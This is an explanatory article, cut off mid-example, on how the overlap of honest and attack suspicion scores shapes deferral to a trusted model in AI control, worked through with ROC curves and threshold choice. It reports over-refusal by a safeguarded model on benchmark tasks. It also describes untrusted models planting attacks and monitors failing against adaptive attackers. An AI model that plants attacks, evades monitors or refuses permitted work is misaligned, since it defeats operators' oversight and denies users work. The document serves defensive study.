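# How the overlap of honest and attack suspicion scores shapes the trade-off in deferring to a trusted model

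## Suspicion scores, thresholds and deferral to a trusted model

Deferral to a trusted model lets operators get work out of an AI system they do not fully trust. The *untrusted model* is the more capable of two models, but its outputs might include deliberate attacks, such as a program with a planted security hole. The *trusted model* is weaker, but the operators judge it safe enough to do the same task in the other model's place. A *monitor* reads each output of the untrusted model and gives it a *suspicion score*, which is higher the more the output looks like an attack. The operators choose a threshold and use outputs that score below it unchanged. When an output scores above the threshold, they *defer* to the trusted model by discarding that output and using the trusted model's work instead.

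Operators accept weaker work on some tasks because a single successful attack could do more damage than many mediocre answers. They could avoid the risk by giving every task to the trusted model, but then they couldn't use the better model at all. The threshold determines how much they use the better model and how much risk they take.

The AI company Anthropic already runs a similar system commercially, though it guards against malicious users rather than a malicious model. Classifiers (small automated systems that look for risky content) are attached to its model Claude Fable 5. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that when a classifier flags a biology request, the request goes to Opus 5, a capable model that knows less biology. The reasoning is the same in both cases. Anthropic accepts that some people will get a less capable model because misuse in a field like biology could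 be catastrophic. It says in its help pages that the safeguards produce false positives and that it wants fewer of them. False positives can be common. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the evaluators behind a test of long tasks called Agents' Last Exam reported that Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of the tasks. Some of these were science questions that the system had labelled "cybersecurity or biology", and an older Opus model took over partway through.

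Machine-learning researchers were studying deferral before it was used to guard against attacks, mostly for other reasons. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) describes a setting in which a model answers what it can and passes the rest to an expert, which may be a larger model or a person. A scorer rates each input, and a threshold on that rating determines who answers. The best rule, which goes back to work by C. K. Chow in 1970, is to defer whenever the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least the penalty for calling the expert. The expert is usually more capable than the model, so deferring improves quality but takes more money or time. Deferral to a trusted model has the same structure, with two differences. The trusted model is less capable than the model it replaces, so deferring improves safety but lowers quality,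 and the score measures how much an output looks like an attack rather than how likely the model is to get the task wrong.

### Two error rates and a curve

An *honest output* does the task as asked. An *attack output* is one meant to cause harm. If every attack scored higher than every honest output, the operators could put the threshold in the gap and stop there. In practice the two sets of scores overlap, and any threshold makes mistakes of two kinds. Suppose that the operators have a test set of 1,000 honest outputs and 100 attacks, that they know which is which, and that they try one threshold:

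| | Score above the threshold (trusted model's work used instead) | Score below the threshold (output goes out unchanged) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest outputs | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Attack outputs | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The *false positive rate* (FPR, written α) is the share of honest outputs that score above the threshold, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. The *true positive rate* (TPR, written R) is the share of attack outputs that score above it, here 80 in 100, or 80%. With *s* for the score and *t* for the threshold,

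$$\alpha(t) = P(s > t \mid \text{honest}), \qquad R(t) = P(s > t \mid \text{attack}).$$

Each rate uses only one row of the table, so neither depends on how common attacks are, as Fawcett (2003) points out in *ROC Graphs*. If the same 100 attacks were mixed with 100,000 honest outputs, the monitor would still have an FPR of 5% and a TPR of 80%. But it would flag 5,000 honest outputs along with the 80 attacks, so fewer than 2 in every 100 flagged outputs would be attacks, compared with 62 in 100 before. Accuracy, however, changes with how common the attacks are. If 1% of patients have a disease, a test that calls everybody healthy is 99% accurate. Metz (2006) uses this example in *Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis* to warn radiologists against relying on accuracy.

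Suppose the operators lower the threshold until the monitor catches 95 of the 100 attacks, and it now also flags 200 honest outputs. The TPR rises to 95% and the FPR to 20%, but the monitor is no better at telling attacks from honest work. Metz gives the example of two equally skilled radiologists reading mammograms. If one recommends a biopsy at the slightest sign of abnormality, that radiologist finds more cancers but also orders more biopsies that turn out negative. Comparing the two using only one TPR and FPR for each could mistake a difference in caution for a difference in skill.

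The *ROC curve* separates them. It plots R against α for every possible threshold, so that a change of threshold is a move along the curve. A better monitor has a different curve, and a higher one, because its two sets of scores overlap less. (The slope of the curve at any point is also a likelihood ratio, which becomes important once the curve measures safety.)

To draw an ROC curve with Fawcett's procedure, the analyst sorts the test outputs by score, highest first, then starts at the corner where both rates are zero and works down the list. In the example above, each attack moves the curve up by a hundredth and each honest output moves it right by a thousandth, until it reaches the opposite corner, where both rates are one. The analyst processes outputs with the same score together, which produces a sloping segment instead of steps.

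This procedure uses only the order of the scores, so a suspicion score need not be a probability, and a monitor that scores outputs from 1 to 10 can have exactly the same curve as one that scores them from 0 to 1. The number of honest outputs in the test set limits how finely the curve can be measured. With 1,000 honest outputs, the smallest step to the right is 0.1%, so any claim about the monitor's performance at an FPR of 0.1% rests on a single honest output. This is a problem because the far left of the graph matters most when negatives vastly outnumber positives, as Fawcett notes they do in many real applications.

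People often summarize the curve by the area under it, or *AUC*. This equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen honest output, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a monitor that ranks every attack above every honest output gives 1. For the example monitor, joining the two measured points to each other and to the corners with straight lines gives an area of about 0.93. Metz also describes the AUC as the average height of the curve. That average covers all false positive rates from 0 to 1, including many that no operator would choose.

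ROC stands for *receiver operating characteristic*, and the receiver was an electronic one. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954), in *The theory of signal detectability*, imagined an observer who watches a varying voltage and then decides whether it is noise alone or a signal plus noise. Huijzer (2024), in *The history of the ROC curve*, traced the name to reports that the same three researchers wrote in 1953. He found no evidence of wartime use in the early papers, although popular accounts date the curve to radar work in the Second World War. According to Acoustics Today (2015), Peterson and Birdsall belonged to a circle around the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group, which studied how people pick out weak radar and sonar signals, and two psychology students there, David Green and John Swets, took the theory into their own field. It suited psychophysics, the study of how sensation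 relates to physical stimuli, where Gustav Fechner had treated sensations as noisy measurements as early as 1860. Diagnostic medicine took up the method in the 1970s and 1980s, according to an article on signal detection in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

### Safety and usefulness

Operators who defer to a trusted model care less about error rates than about what the whole arrangement delivers. Two quantities describe that.

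*Safety* is the share of attack outputs that the trusted model's work replaces. It is the same as the TPR, which is 80% at the threshold in the table. The definition assumes that the replacement is harmless, which is what "trusted" means here. At 80% safety, 20 of every 100 attacks still go through, and whether that is tolerable depends on how many attacks there are and how much harm each can do.

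*Usefulness* is the average quality of the work on honest tasks, whichever model did it. Putting a number on it requires some scale of quality. Say that the untrusted model's honest work earns 90 points out of 100 on average and the trusted model's earns 60. The difference of 30 points is the *quality gap*. At the threshold in the table, 950 honest tasks get work worth 90 and 50 get work worth 60, so usefulness is

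$$0.95 \times 90 + 0.05 \times 60 = 88.5.$$

This sum assumes that the 50 flagged tasks are ordinary ones, on which each model does as well as it usually does.

The second term in the sum distinguishes deferral from refusal. If the operators threw flagged outputs away, those 50 tasks would add nothing to the sum and usefulness would be 85.5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, an independent company that runs benchmarks of economically useful tasks, published two sets of scores for Claude Fable 5. One set included the fallback model's answers, and the other counted each refusal as a failure. Usefulness as defined here corresponds to the first set.

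Each threshold therefore yields a pair of numbers, and plotting the pairs for every threshold gives the *safety–usefulness curve*. Researchers who route easy work to models that cost less to run plot a similar curve. *Cost-Aware Routing for Efficient Text-To-Image Generation* (2025) defines a "deferral curve" as average quality plotted against average cost as a setting of the router varies. The safety–usefulness curve has a safety axis in place of the cost axis.

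### The two ends, and the line between them

If the operators set the threshold above every score, they never defer. Every honest task gets the untrusted model's work and every attack goes through, so usefulness is 90 and safety is 0%. If they set it below every score, they always defer, and the trusted model does everything, so usefulness is 60 and safety is 100%. These two results are the same for every monitor, because the ranking of outputs doesn't matter when the operators defer on all of them or none. The monitor affects only the results at thresholds in between. With a perfect monitor, one of those thresholds would give 100% safety with usefulness still at 90.

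Random deferral provides a baseline for judging a real path. Suppose that operators ignore the outputs and defer each one with probability *p*. On average, the same fraction *p* of attacks and honest work goes to the trusted model, so safety is *p* and usefulness is 90 − 30*p*. Both change linearly with *p*, so the path is a straight line from one end to the other, and every 5-point gain in safety lowers usefulness by 1.5 points. On a ROC graph, the same policy gives the diagonal, where FPR and TPR are equal. A monitor whose scores carry no information does no better than random deferral. If a monitor does worse, Fawcett's remedy is to reverse its decisions.

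The straight line is a standard baseline in research on deferral. For instance, *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences* (2025) reports the area under each method's deferral curve as a percentage improvement over a random rejector, whose trade-off between cost and quality is linear.

The example monitor does very well compared with random replacement. Replacing 80% of attacks at random would mean replacing 80% of honest work too, which would lower usefulness to 66; with the monitor, it stays at 88.5. But the monitor's advantage varies widely along the curve. The first 1.5-point drop in usefulness raises safety by 80 points. Lowering the threshold to the second setting, where the monitor flags 200 honest outputs and 95 attacks, reduces usefulness by another 4.5 points, to 84, and raises safety by 15 points. Deferring on everything to catch the last 5 attacks in every 100 reduces usefulness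 by a further 24 points.

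## How the ROC curve becomes the safety–usefulness curve

Let *U*₁ and *U*₀ be the average quality of the untrusted and the trusted model's work on honest tasks, so that the quality gap is *U*₁ − *U*₀. At any false positive rate α, the earlier sum for usefulness, *u*, becomes

$$u = (1-\alpha)U_1 + \alpha U_0 = U_1 - \alpha(U_1 - U_0).$$

Safety, *S*, is simply *R*(α). Solving the first equation for α and substituting gives the safety–usefulness curve in one line:

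$$S = R\left(\frac{U_1 - u}{U_1 - U_0}\right).$$

Only the function *R* depends on the monitor. Flipping the ROC curve left to right and relabeling the horizontal axis to run from *U*₀ to *U*₁ gives the safety–usefulness curve. The vertical axis stays the same. The perfect monitor's corner moves from the top left to the top right, and the ROC diagonal becomes the straight line of random deferral.

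Comparisons between monitors carry over from the ROC curve to the safety–usefulness curve. *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (Pic, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines one curve as dominating another if it is at least as high at every false positive rate and higher at some. A monitor whose ROC curve dominates another's gives at least as much safety at every level of usefulness, however good or bad the two models are. If two ROC curves cross, the safety–usefulness curves cross at the same α.

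The quality gap sets only the width of the graph. With a gap of 0.03 instead of 0.3, the operators would lose a tenth as much usefulness at every point on the curve. A better trusted model therefore lets them reach the same level of safety with less loss of usefulness, even if nobody improves the monitor.

The shape comes from *R*, and *R* compares two sets of scores. Write *G*₀(*t*) and *G*₁(*t*) for the false and true positive rates at threshold *t*. Then

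$$R(\alpha) = G_1\{G_0^{-1}(\alpha)\}.$$

At a false positive rate of α, the ROC curve gives the share of attacks that score above the threshold exceeded by only a share α of honest outputs. *Design-based causal inference for ROC curves* (Li and Yu, 2026) uses the same function in an educational experiment, where it can give the share of treated students who would score above the cutoff for the top tenth of untreated students. Untreated students set the threshold in that experiment, as honest outputs do here. If a few more honest outputs get very high scores, the threshold for a 1% false positive rate rises and safety at that rate falls, even though no attack's score has changed.

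### The slope is a likelihood ratio

Suppose that the operators lower the threshold very slightly, from *t* to *t* − d*t*. The monitor now flags a few more honest outputs, a share *f*₀(*t*) d*t* of them, and a few more attacks, a share *f*₁(*t*) d*t*, where *f*₀ and *f*₁ are the densities of the two sets of scores. The false positive rate rises by the first amount and the true positive rate by the second, so the slope of the ROC curve is

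$$R'(\alpha) = \frac{f_1(t)}{f_0(t)}.$$

The slope of the ROC curve, *R*′(α), is the likelihood ratio at the threshold, or how many times as common that score is among attacks as among honest outputs. A small loss of usefulness raises safety by *R*′(α)/(*U*₁ − *U*₀) times that loss.

The formula doesn't include outputs that score well above the threshold. The gain from lowering the threshold further therefore depends entirely on the mix of honest and attack outputs just below it, even if the monitor has already caught hundreds of obvious attacks.

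The *knee* is the part of the curve where this slope changes quickly from steep to shallow. A slope of 1 is a convenient dividing line, because there the operators gain one percentage point of safety for each additional percentage point of false positives. In a sharp knee, the likelihood ratio falls from well above 1 to well below 1 within a short horizontal distance. Horizontal distance is a share of honest outputs, so the knee is sharp when few honest outputs have ambiguous scores and spreads out when many do.

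All of this assumes that a higher score is stronger evidence of an attack, meaning that the likelihood ratio never falls as the score rises. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (Gneiting and Vogel, 2018) proves that this is equivalent to the curve being concave, with a slope that never increases from left to right. *Optimal ROC Curves from Score Variable Threshold Tests* (Medlock and Oppenheim, 2020) adds that if thresholding a score produces a concave curve, no other rule based on that score can catch more attacks at the same false positive rate.

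### A score with five levels

In this example, a monitor rates every output from 1 to 5. Its test results are in the second and third columns of the table below. The quality figures are *U*₁ = 0.9 and *U*₀ = 0.6. For each level, the right-hand half of the table gives the results when the operators flag outputs rated at that level or higher.

| Level | Share of honest outputs | Share of attacks | Likelihood ratio | FPR | Safety | Usefulness | Safety gained per 0.001 of usefulness lost at this level |
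|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 40% | 40 | 1% | 40% | 0.897 | 13.3 points |
| 4 | 2% | 30% | 15 | 3% | 70% | 0.891 | 5.0 points |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 3 | 8% | 85% | 0.876 | 1.0 point |
| 2 | 12% | 10% | 0.83 | 20% | 95% | 0.840 | 0.28 points |
| 1 | 80% | 5% | 0.06 | 100% | 100% | 0.600 | 0.02 points |

The slope rule still holds with only five levels, even though there are no densities. Each level gives one straight piece of the curve, whose slope is the level's share of attacks divided by its share of honest outputs, as *Properties of the Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood ROC Model* (2013) explains. At level 4, the slope is 30/2, or 15.

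The first 70 points of safety reduce usefulness by 0.009, and the last 5 reduce it by 0.24. In between, the slope falls from 15 to 0.83 as the false positive rate rises from 3% to 20%, so the curve has a rounded knee. It is rounded because 17% of honest outputs are at levels 2 and 3. If these outputs and the 3% at levels 4 and 5 were all at level 1, the curve would rise straight to 95% safety with no loss of usefulness and then bend sharply.

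The curve is no longer concave if the top two levels are swapped, so that level 5 holds 2% of honest outputs and 30% of attacks while level 4 holds 1% and 40%. Flagging level 5 now gives 30% safety at a 2% false positive rate, and flagging both levels gives 70% at 3%, as before, so the slope rises from 15 to 40. Flagging a random two thirds of the outputs at both levels would do better than flagging level 5 alone, giving 47% safety at the same 2% false positive rate. Gneiting and Vogel quote medical statisticians who call direct use of a score with a non-concave curve irrational, and unethical in medical decisions.

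The random rule repairs the curve without any new information about the outputs. Flagging level 4 before level 5 would be better still and would restore the curve in the table. Medlock and Oppenheim give a procedure for finding the best curve from a non-concave one without knowing the underlying densities.

### Ties, and the points between levels

A threshold treats everything at the same suspicion level alike, so the operators of the five-level monitor can choose a false positive rate of 1% or 3%, but no threshold gives 2%.

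Scores from language models are often this lumpy. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that when models grade other models' answers, taking the single most likely grade produces ties more often than any other method it tried. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) had several models rate solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. OpenAI's open-weight models used much of the scale, while Alibaba's largest Qwen judge put most solutions near 10.

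Asking for a probability instead of a grade doesn't necessarily help. In *Auditing the Judge* (2026), Gemma 3 gave the verdict "yes" a probability within 0.02 of 0 or 1 for 1,270 of 1,319 records from a set of school mathematics problems. It produced only 144 different values, compared with 688 for Llama 3.1 on nearly the same number of records. These models were judging answers rather than looking for attacks, but a monitor that asks a language model for a number could easily have the same problem.

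Operators can reach the missing points by breaking ties at random. For a false positive rate of 2%, they flag everything at level 5 and half of what is at level 4:

$$\alpha = 1\% + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 2\% = 2\%, \qquad R = 40\% + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 30\% = 55\%.$$

In general, the fraction to flag is the remaining false positive allowance divided by the share of honest outputs at that level. Li and Yu define their curve with this fraction so that α is always the exact false positive rate. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, describe this as a weighted coin flip for each case, which chooses between the classifiers at the two ends of a segment. Measured points can therefore be joined with straight lines. Every point on the line is a usable policy, although it treats two outputs with identical scores differently and achieves its rates only on average.

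A finer score could do better than the straight line. Suppose a more careful reading split level 4 into two groups, each containing 1% of all honest outputs, with 22% of attacks in the more suspicious group and 8% in the other. Flagging level 5 and the more suspicious group would give 62% safety at a 2% false positive rate, compared with 55% for the coin. A finer score helps unless the likelihood ratio is constant throughout the level.

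At the other extreme, suppose the monitor merged its levels into two, with 4 and 5 marked "suspicious" and the rest "fine". The operators could still get 70% safety at a 3% false positive rate. But to reach 95% safety by deferring on "fine" outputs at random, they would need a false positive rate of about 84%, and usefulness would be 0.65 instead of 0.84. So a flat stretch in a measured curve may come from lost detail in the scores, and the operators should check for tied scores before concluding that honest work and attacks are hard to tell apart.

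Ties also make it important to state whether an output that scores exactly at the threshold is flagged. With the threshold at level 4, flagging only outputs above it gives a false positive rate of 1%, while flagging those at or above it gives 3%. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found a discrepancy of this kind in an audit of monitors for AI agents, where earlier files had recorded the looser comparison. No test score equaled its threshold, so correcting the rule didn't change any decisions, but with five levels it would have changed many.

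### Choosing a point on the curve

The curve lists what is possible and leaves the choice open. To choose, the operators need to know how common attacks are and how bad each kind of mistake is. Let π be the share of outputs that are attacks, *c*_FN the cost of letting an attack through and *c*_FP the cost of replacing an honest output. The expected loss per output is

$$L(\alpha) = \pi\, c_{FN}\,[1 - R(\alpha)] + (1-\pi)\, c_{FP}\,\alpha.$$

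Lowering the threshold shrinks the first term and increases the second. On a smooth concave curve, the loss is smallest where the two changes balance:

$$R'(\alpha) = \frac{(1-\pi)\,c_{FP}}{\pi\, c_{FN}}.$$

*CAD optimal operating point*, a textbook chapter on computer-aided detection in radiology, credits the rule to Metz in 1978. Provost and Fawcett explain it geometrically. All points with the same expected loss lie on a straight line with this slope, and lines nearer the top left have a lower loss. The best threshold is at the point where the curve meets the highest line that still touches it.

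A medical example in the National Research Council's *The Optimal Criterion for Positivity in Screening* (2005) shows how strongly the best point on the curve depends on π. Finding the disease early adds half a year of life, and a false positive takes away 0.05 years through the risks of follow-up surgery. If 10% of the people screened have the disease, the target slope is 0.9, which on that test's curve means a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 17%. If 1% have it, there are many more healthy people for each sick one, so the slope rises to 9.9 and the best rates drop to 42% and 1%, even though the test, the benefit and the harm are the same.

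With deferral, the cost of a false positive is the quality gap. Suppose that one attack occurs in every 1,000 outputs, that *c*_FP is 0.3, and that the operators measure the harm of an attack in the same units, where 1 is the value of a task done perfectly. For the five-level monitor, the rule gives these choices:

| Harm of one attack, in perfectly done tasks | Levels to flag | FPR | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
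| Less than 7.5 | None | 0% | 0% |
| 7.5 to 20 | 5 | 1% | 40% |
| 20 to 100 | 4 and 5 | 3% | 70% |
| 100 to 360 | 3 to 5 | 8% | 85% |
| 360 to 4,800 | 2 to 5 | 20% | 95% |
| More than 4,800 | All | 100% | 100% |

The curve is made of straight segments, so a range of target slopes leads to the same corner. *On the choice of using raw or demographically-corrected scores* (2026) uses the slopes on either side of such a corner. At the 3% point, the slope is 15 on the left and 3 on the right, so any target between 3 and 15 selects that point. If the target exactly equals a segment's slope, every point on that segment is equally good, as *The VOROS* (2024) notes, and breaking ties at random does no harm.

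The ranges in the table are widest where the slope drops most. Flagging levels 2 to 5 is the best choice for any harm between 360 and 4,800, a thirteenfold range. A sharp knee therefore helps operators who can estimate the harm only roughly, because very different estimates lead to the same threshold. On a curve that bends gradually, each revision of the estimate moves the best point.

Harm is hard to price, and nobody has a reliable figure for how often an untrusted model will attack, so operators will know both only roughly. If an attack costs 500 and occurs once in 1,000 outputs, they should flag levels 2 to 5. If it occurs once in 10,000, they should flag only levels 4 and 5, and safety falls from 95% to 70%. Provost and Fawcett suggest working with a range of slopes rather than one number. In their example, negatives outnumber positives by five to one, a false alarm costs \$10 to \$20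 and a miss costs \$200 to \$250, so the target slope lies between 0.2 and 0.5. Operators can then check whether every slope in the range leads to roughly the same point on the curve.

Some designers weigh the two kinds of error explicitly. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) considers a customer-service system in which 2% of replies contain mistakes, a mistake that reaches a customer costs \$50 and a false alarm costs \$0.42. The tangent rule gives a target slope of 0.41, so the designers should accept more than two extra percentage points of false positives to catch one more percentage point of mistakes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested monitors for malicious cyber requests and chose thresholds by minimizing a weighted sum of error rates. It gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic, which favours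 a high threshold.

A popular shortcut is to pick the point furthest above the diagonal, where *R* − α, known as Youden's index, is largest. For the five-level monitor, this is the 8% point. The shortcut doesn't require anyone to state how bad a missed attack is relative to a false positive, but *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* points out that it implies a ratio anyway, because it always sets the target slope to 1. If one output in 1,000 is an attack, the shortcut treats a missed attack as 999 times as bad as a false positive. If one in 100 is an attack, the ratio falls to 99. It's hard to see why the harm of an attack should depend on how rare attacks are.

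### Caps on false positives, workload and wasted alarms

Operators who can't put a price on attacks may still know what they can't tolerate. They might insist, for example, that usefulness stay at 0.885 or above. With a quality gap of 0.3, this is the same as capping the false positive rate at 5%, and the task becomes

$$\max_t R(t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \alpha(t) \le 5\%.$$

Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson criterion, and Gao uses it to define what a good alarm policy should achieve. On the ROC graph, the cap is a vertical line, and the best permitted point is where the curve crosses that line. The five-level monitor reaches this point by flagging everything at levels 4 and 5 and 40% of level 3, which gives a safety of 76%.

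A cap on the number of flagged outputs behaves a little differently because attacks use it up as well. Suppose that the trusted model can take on 3,000 of every 100,000 tasks, and that 100 of the outputs are attacks. The permitted points satisfy

$$99{,}900\,\alpha + 100\,R \le 3{,}000.$$

The boundary slopes down to the right, but it is almost vertical when attacks are this rare. The five-level monitor can reach a false positive rate of at most 2.9%, with 69% safety, which is nearly the same as under a plain 3% cap.

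The operators may also want most alarms to be worth someone's attention. *Precision* is the share of flagged outputs that are attacks. Requiring a precision of at least *q* means that

$$R \ge \frac{q\,(1-\pi)}{(1-q)\,\pi}\,\alpha,$$

so the permitted points lie above a line through the origin. At one attack in 1,000, a precision of just 2% requires *R* to be at least 20 times α. The five-level monitor meets that up to a false positive rate of about 3.5%. A precision of 10% would require a ratio of 111, and its best ratio is 40, so no threshold would do.

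Whether precision matters depends on what happens to flagged outputs. Hospital staff who get too many false alarms start to ignore them. *Partial VOROS* (Ratigan, Heuton and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which the median minimum precision that critical-care doctors in South Korea asked for was 28.5%. When deferral is automatic, the trusted model redoes every flagged output however many are false alarms, and the wasted work already counts as lost usefulness. A separate precision limit is therefore unnecessary unless people read the flagged outputs. The capacity limit applies either way if the trusted model's time or computing power is scarce.

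Ratigan and colleagues combine the precision limit with the capacity limit. In the ordinary case, where attacks are in the minority and the precision limit is above the base rate, the permitted region is a triangle or a quadrilateral. If the capacity is smaller than the number of attacks, the region excludes even the perfect classifier. If the capacity is large enough, only the precision limit matters.

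They then applied this to published curves for three scores that warn hospital staff when a patient is getting worse. The data covered 362,926 stays at seven Connecticut hospitals, and 4.6% of the patients deteriorated. An earlier analysis had concluded that one of the scores, NEWS, outperformed the other two. But the curves cross, so the best score depended on the limits on staff capacity and precision. NEWS was best once staff could respond to alarms for more than 5% of cases. With less capacity, its successor NEWS2 was best under strict precision limits, and the third score, the Rothman Index, was best under looser ones. Curves for deferral monitors could easily cross too, and the better monitor would then depend on how much usefulness the operators can give up.

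Limits that hold on test data may not hold afterwards. In a separate experiment on predicting deaths in intensive care, Ratigan and colleagues required a precision of 0.5. Some models that met this limit on one set of patients reached only about 0.44 on another set from the same source. The team suggests setting a slightly stricter limit than necessary.

### What the mapping assumes

The equation for *S* counts every deferred attack as stopped. If the trusted model's work stopped only 98% of the attacks it replaced, safety would be 0.98 × *R*(α), which cannot exceed 98% at any threshold. Deferral could fail in this way if an agent had already sent a file before the monitor read its output, because replacing the output would not undo the transfer.

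The equation for *u* uses one quality gap for all honest tasks, which is accurate only if the gap does not depend on the suspicion score. If the monitor tends to flag hard tasks, where the untrusted model's lead is largest, each false positive lowers quality by more than 0.3, and usefulness on the horizontal axis no longer falls linearly with the false positive rate.

*R* is calculated from the scores of a fixed set of test attacks, so any measured curve overstates safety against a strategic attacker. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success rate of attacks that adapt to the defence.

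## Bell-shaped scores: where the sharp knee comes from

The simplest model of a monitor with continuous scores assumes that honest and attack suspicion scores each follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with the same spread, and that attacks score higher on average. If we measure scores in standard deviations from the average honest score, honest scores are N(0, 1) and attack scores are N(*d*, 1). The distance between the two averages, *d*, determines the whole ROC curve. Psychologists write it *d′* ("d prime"). Swets (1986), in *Indices of Discrimination or Diagnostic Accuracy*, notes that this model was the first case detection theorists considered.

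Let Φ(*x*) be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. At threshold *t*, the monitor flags a share Φ(−*t*) of honest outputs and a share Φ(*d* − *t*) of attacks. For a false positive rate of α, the threshold has to be −Φ⁻¹(α), and putting that into the second expression gives

$$R(\alpha) = \Phi\{d + \Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\}.$$

For example, a 5% false positive rate requires a threshold 1.64 standard deviations above the average honest score. If *d* is 3, that threshold is 1.36 standard deviations below the average attack score, so 91% of attacks score above it.

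The AUC follows from the difference between a random attack's score and a random honest output's score. The difference has mean *d* and variance 2, because the variances of independent scores add, so it is positive with probability

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

*One ROC Curve and Cutoff Analysis*, a manual from the statistics software company NCSS, gives a more general formula that reduces to this one when the spreads are equal. *ROC Analyses Based on Measuring Evidence* (Al Labadi, Evans and Liang, 2021) gives 0.760 for *d* = 1, which matches the first row below.

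| *d* | AUC | Safety at 1% FPR | Safety at 5% FPR | Safety at 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 9% | 26% | 39% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 37% | 64% | 76% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 75% | 91% | 96% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 95% | 99% | 99.7% |

Operators who can accept replacing only 1% of honest work gain the most from a better monitor. Going from *d* = 2 to *d* = 3 doubles safety, from 37% to 75%, although the AUC rises by only 0.06. At *d* = 1, deferring at a 1% false positive rate stops fewer than one attack in ten.

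### Estimating *d* from test results

A single threshold is enough to estimate *d*, because rearranging the formula for *R* gives

$$d = \Phi^{-1}(R) - \Phi^{-1}(\alpha).$$

In *Signal Detection Theory*, Landy works through an experiment in which an observer reports 47 of 60 signals and also reports a signal on 21 of 60 trials that had none. This gives a *d* of 1.17.

The monitor in the first example had 80% safety at a 5% false positive rate and 95% safety at a 20% false positive rate. Both points give *d* = 2.49, so one pair of bell curves fits them exactly. The AUC is then 0.96, higher than the earlier 0.93 because the straight lines used there to join the points lie below the fitted curve.

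An analyst can test the model by calculating *d* at several thresholds. If the model is right, the values should all be the same, apart from sampling error. Equivalently, plotting one rate against the other, after converting both to standard-deviation units with Φ⁻¹, should give a straight line with a slope of 1. When the spreads differ, the slope is the honest standard deviation divided by the attack standard deviation, according to *An overview of methods for receiver operating characteristic analysis* (2024).

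The five-level monitor fails this test, because its thresholds give *d* values of 2.07, 2.41, 2.44 and 2.49, starting from the strictest. With a constant *d* of 2.49, it would have reached 56% safety instead of 40% at a 1% false positive rate. The plotted points have a slope greater than 1, as happens when honest scores spread more widely than attack scores.

Real data often violate the equal-spread assumption too. Swets calls it restrictive and says the data do not support it. In early detection experiments with human observers, most curves were lopsided, which implied a wider spread for signals than for noise, the reverse of the five-level monitor. Operators therefore have no good reason to assume equal spreads without checking. The equal-spread model is still useful because it shows how separation alone produces a knee.

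The formulas depend only on the order of the scores, so they also hold for scores that aren't bell-shaped, as long as some order-preserving change of scale would turn both the honest and attack scores into bell curves with the same spread. A monitor that reports probabilities between 0 and 1 could meet this condition even if its raw scores pile up near those limits.

### Where the knee is, and why it is sharp

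Dividing the two normal densities gives the likelihood ratio, and so the slope of the ROC curve, at threshold *t*:

$$R'(\alpha) = \frac{e^{-(t-d)^2/2}}{e^{-t^2/2}} = e^{\,dt - d^2/2}.$$

When the spreads are equal, the ratio always rises with the score, as de Paula, Mouriño and Domingues (2026) note in *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection under Scale Mixtures of Skew-Normal*. The curve is therefore concave, so a single threshold is the best way to use the score.

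The slope is 1 when *dt* = *d*²/2, so *t* = *d*/2. This threshold is halfway between the two averages, where the bell curves cross. The false positive rate there is Φ(−*d*/2) and safety is Φ(*d*/2), so the share of honest outputs flagged equals the share of attacks missed.

To see how sharp the knee is, we can measure how much of the horizontal axis the curve takes to go from a slope of 10 to a slope of 0.1:

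| *d* | Threshold where the slope is 1 | FPR there | Safety there | FPR where the slope is 10 | FPR where the slope is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 31% | 69% | 0.3% | 96% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 16% | 84% | 1.6% | 56% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 7% | 93% | 1.2% | 23% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2% | 98% | 0.5% | 8% |

At *d* = 1 the change is spread over almost the entire graph, so the bend is hardly a knee. At *d* = 4 the change spans only about 7 percentage points of honest outputs, over which safety rises from 92% to 99.5%.

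Greater separation sharpens the knee. The likelihood ratio is exponential in the threshold, so lowering the threshold by one standard deviation divides the ratio by *e*ᵈ, which is 2.7 when *d* is 1 and 55 when *d* is 4. The range of scores over which the slope falls from 10 to 0.1 is therefore a quarter as wide at *d* = 4 as at *d* = 1.

That range of scores also moves further into the upper tail of the honest distribution, where there are few honest outputs. At *d* = 1 the range includes the average honest score, but at *d* = 4 it starts 1.4 standard deviations above it. Together, the two effects make the corresponding range of false positive rates about thirteen times narrower.

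### Choosing a threshold at two levels of stakes

For a target slope *m*, the tangent rule has an exact solution in this model, which Landy derives by taking logarithms:

$$t^* = \frac{d}{2} + \frac{\ln m}{d}.$$

Suppose that *d* is 3, one output in 1,000 is an attack, and the quality gap is 0.2, with the untrusted model's honest work worth 0.9 on average. Let the harm of a successful attack equal the value of 100 perfectly done tasks. The target slope is then

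$$m = \frac{0.999 \times 0.2}{0.001 \times 100} \approx 2.$$

The best threshold is 1.5 + 0.69/3, or about 1.73. It's slightly stricter than the point where the slope is 1, and it gives a false positive rate of 4.2% and 90% safety. If the harm is 10,000 tasks instead, the target slope is 0.02 and the best threshold falls to about 0.20:

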